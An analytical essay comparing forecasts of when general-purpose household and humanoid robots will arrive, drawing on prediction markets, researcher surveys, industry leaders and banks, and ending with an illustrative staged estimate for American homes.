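Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has more precisely worded questions. In April 2026, it and Epoch AI launched a series on robots. By October, forecasters expected robots on sale to become able to assemble IKEA furniture unaided in November 2029 and build a personal computer in February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to become able to build a small house in August 2032. Between 16 and 32 people had answered each question, so a few new forecasters could move these dates a lot. The series also has a question on how far robots will have spread through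 American homes before 2033, but the forecast is that 3.71 criteria will be met, which doesn't translate into a share of homes.

An older Metaculus (2024) question, about a "reliable and general household robot", is closer to Wang's test. In October 2025 its median forecast was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The median for a robot that changes diapers was July 2041, so forecasters evidently thought a robot could count as a general household robot without being able to change diapers.

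These estimates can change quickly. In October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus was about a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the figure on *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* had risen to 74%. The 2032 estimate for a household robot may therefore be out of date too.

In a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave an even chance that within about six years a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's employee. That forecast was several years too early, since in early 2026 Rivière and Denain still rated laundry folding as validated only in the lab and found household robots much slower than people.

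The 2023 survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The review attributes part of the gap to the time it takes to deploy machines. But respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A machine that beats people at every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording.

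In another survey, 65 British and Japanese AI experts estimated that 39% of the time people spend on chores could be automated by 2033. Verdict reports this as a prediction that robots would do 39% of home chores, but the estimate includes time saved by software, such as online grocery shopping. It is also weak evidence of whether families would buy a robot.

Banks mostly forecast how many robots there will be. Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050. Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, with 62% of them in homes, according to Fortune (2026). The financial firm Macquarie expects humanoids to start entering homes in the late 2030s.

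| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Forecast | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do 70–80% of everyday tasks without special training | Wang He, August 2026 | About 2028 | Comparison with language models | Founder of Galbot |
| Robots run households on their own | Levine, September 2025 | 2030 (median) | Judgement | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus, October 2025 | August 2032 (median) | 53 people's forecasts combined | None obvious |
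| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (median) | Survey | Many work in AI |
| Tesla sells Optimus to the public | Musk, January 2026 | By the end of 2027 | Company plan | Head of Tesla |
| American consumers can get a Tesla robot | Metaculus, October 2025 | May 2029 (median) | 161 people's forecasts combined | None obvious |
| Wide use of humanoids, probably in factories | Huang, March 2025 | Within five years | Judgement | Sells chips to robot makers |
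| Profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity | Brooks, September 2025 | After September 2035 | Judgement, based partly on touch sensing | Co-founded two makers of wheeled robots |
| A billion humanoids in use | Morgan Stanley | By 2050 | Market model | Advises investors |
| 3 billion humanoids, 62% in homes | Bank of America, 2026 | By 2060 | Market model | Advises investors |

A median date implies a 50% chance that the event happens by then. Wang He, Musk, Huang and Brooks gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how surprised they would be if their dates were wrong by a few years.

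### How much disagreement remains

Sarma and colleagues sort AI forecasts by whether they concern capability, deployment or the transformation of society. Sorting the robot forecasts in a similar way removes much of the disagreement. The three forecasts about what a robot can do in everyday settings, by Wang He, Levine and the Metaculus forecasters, fall between 2028 and 2032, a spread of four years compared with 33 for the whole table.

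The forecasts agree less than they appear to, because the three events still differ in difficulty. If a family made 20 requests a day, Wang He's robot would fail at four to six of them. Levine's robot has to run the house without help, so his forecast of 2030 is much bolder than Wang He's forecast of 2028.

Musk's date and the Metaculus median for when robots will go on sale are 17 months apart. Brooks could accept either date, since Tesla might sell robots at a loss or sell ones that can't do much. But his forecast is hard to reconcile with Levine's. If robots could run whole households by 2030, some company would very probably make a profit from one before late 2035, if only by renting it to people who already pay for a cleaner. Both forecasts could be right under a strict definition of "humanoid", because Levine's robots might have wheels, but Brooks expects people to call such robots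 humanoids anyway.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about touch. Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and that AI developers have no collection of touch data comparable to their collections of images and recorded speech. He doubts that videos of people working can replace such data. Physical Intelligence instead puts a camera on the robot's wrist, close enough to show the fingers deforming as they grip, as Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American. Holson chose his household challenges partly as a prediction of what robots would soon be able to do, and robots completed several within months. These results favour Levine, although Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about half the time.

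The banks disagree about where robots will work as well as how many there will be. Morgan Stanley says about 90% of the billion robots it forecasts for 2050 will work in industry and commerce, which leaves roughly 100 million for homes. Bank of America forecasts about 1.9 billion in homes in 2060. For both to be right, the number in homes would have to grow by about 34% a year throughout the 2050s.

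A forecast can also conflict with current production. In October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million sold for domestic tasks before 2031. If total humanoid shipments doubled every year from IDC's 2025 count, companies would ship only about 1.1 million for all uses by then. To reach the Metaculus estimate, shipments would have to grow much faster, and households would have to become the main buyers almost immediately.

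The dates also roughly follow the forecasters' professional interests. The founders and chief executives gave dates between 2027 and 2030, the Metaculus forecasters were somewhat later, and Brooks, who has built his career on wheeled robots, was later still. Four company leaders are too few to establish a bias, and their early dates may instead reflect that people who expect fast progress are more likely to start robot companies. Still, it would be a mistake to treat their dates as four independent opinions.

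### A forecast fitted to another forecast

In *When will androids outnumber humans?* (November 2026), Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel model the number of humanoids with an equation adapted from research on human population growth. They require the model to reach a billion in 2050, so its result doesn't add scientific support for that figure.

1. They set the number of humanoids at 10,000 in 2025 and a billion in 2050. The 2050 figure is Morgan Stanley's.
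2. For the years in between, they take Morgan Stanley's projection for the United States, which rises from 40,000 humanoids in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050.
3. They divide each American figure by 62.7 million and multiply by a billion. The American figure for 2040 is 8.4 million, so the world figure is 8.4 ÷ 62.7 × 1 billion ≈ 134 million.
4. They choose the constants in their equation so that its curve passes close to these points.

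The equation is

da/dt = (q + r × a) × exp(K × a^γ),

where a is the number of humanoids in billions. The constant q represents production that doesn't depend on how many already exist, and r represents growth in proportion to that number. K and γ control how growth changes as the number rises, and the fitted K is negative, so growth slows.

The fitted curve gives 137 million humanoids in 2040, close to the 134 million in the input data. It fits the 12 data points better than standard growth curves do, but 11 of those points come from Morgan Stanley. The close match therefore shows that the equation can reproduce the bank's forecast. It isn't evidence that the forecast is right, so the paper doesn't count as an independent source for the timing.

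Zaccone and colleagues call their fit a scenario calibration and write that it isn't evidence of predictive accuracy. They also don't predict that humanoids will outnumber people soon. If the fitted curve continued, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. To match the human population by 2050, the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% every year for 25 years.

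The paper finds that robots that build robots can sustain their own numbers only if they build more robots than wear out. This result doesn't depend on Morgan Stanley's figures, but it doesn't give a date either.

### An illustrative estimate for American homes

The estimate below is an illustration of how to combine the stages. It isn't a forecast, because several of its inputs are guesses. It asks when a tenth of American homes might have a robot that follows spoken commands:

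year a robot passes Wang's test + years until a company sells a suitable robot + years until a tenth of homes have one.

For the test, the middle case uses 2030, a little later than Wang Xingxing's most recent range and a little earlier than the Metaculus date for a more reliable robot. The early case uses Wang He's date of 2028, and the late case uses 2036, the last year in Wang Xingxing's August range.

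The gap between the test and a product could be as short as one year if a company can install the new model on a robot it already sells. It could be as long as 13 years, the time from the DARPA Urban Challenge to Waymo's public service. The middle case uses five years, a guess at how long a company would need to make the robot reliable and safe enough to sell.

For the last stage, suppose companies sell 200,000 robots to American homes in the first year and sales double every year. After six years they have sold

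200,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 12.6 million.

The country has roughly 130 million households, so that is 9.7% of them if every robot goes to a different home and none breaks. If each robot lasts only three years, 11.2 million still work, or 8.6%. The drop is small because most of the robots are new.

Six years is optimistic, because at this pace sales pass 1.7% of households in the fourth year, whereas the postwar products that Golder and Tellis studied took an average of six years to reach that level. Starting with 400,000 robots instead of 200,000 shortens the estimate by only one year, which gives the early case of five years. The robot vacuum is a reasonable guide for the late case. Judging by the surveys from 2015 and 2021, it probably reached a tenth of American homes around 2018, 16 years after the Roomba's launch. Sales starting at 200,000 would take that long if they grew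 by only about 17% a year.

| Stage | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passes Wang's test | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Years to a product on sale | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Years to a tenth of homes | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| A tenth of homes have one | 2034 | 2041 | 2065 |

Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others at their middle values, shows how much each one matters.

| Input changed | Earliest result | Latest result | Difference |
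|---|---|---|---|
| Year of passing the test | 2039 | 2047 | 8 years |
| Years to a product on sale | 2037 | 2049 | 12 years |
| Years to a tenth of homes | 2040 | 2051 | 11 years |

The wait for a product affects the result most, but the inputs are too rough to say reliably that it matters more than the last stage, the product's spread. The date of passing the test matters least, even though it gets most of the attention. Passing in 2029 instead of 2027 changes the final date by two years, while sales that grow like the robot vacuum's instead of doubling every year change it by ten.

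The early case also runs into a supply problem. According to 闫 (2026), in *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*, the Chinese count of more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 was 97% of the world total. The rest of the world therefore shipped about 1,200, or roughly 2,500 a year. If the American ban on new Chinese humanoids lasts, makers elsewhere would have to go from 2,500 robots in 2026 to 400,000 in 2029, when sales begin in the early case. Their output would have to grow more than fivefold every year, faster than American synthetic rubber production grew during the war. The middle case is much easier, because it needs 200,000 robots in 2035, or growth of about 63% a year. Designs with wheels might avoid the ban, but 2034 still looks barely achievable.

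The middle date matches Morgan Stanley's projection that the number of humanoid robots in the United States will pass 13 million in about 2041. This is a coincidence and shouldn't add confidence in the date. In the bank's world forecast, only a tenth of humanoids are in homes. If the same share applied in the United States, even the bank's American total for 2050 would put them in 5% of households.

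The early and late cases each assume that all three inputs fall at the same end of their ranges. That would be very unlikely if the inputs were independent, but they probably aren't. If AI models stop improving, robots will pass the test later, take longer to become reliable enough to sell, and attract fewer buyers. This link makes the late case more likely than it would be with independent inputs.

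The sum also always produces a year, even though household robots might never reach a tenth of homes. If there is a 20% chance that they never do, the overall median is the year by which they have reached that level in 62.5% of the cases where they eventually do, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If 2041 is the median for those cases alone, the overall median must be later.
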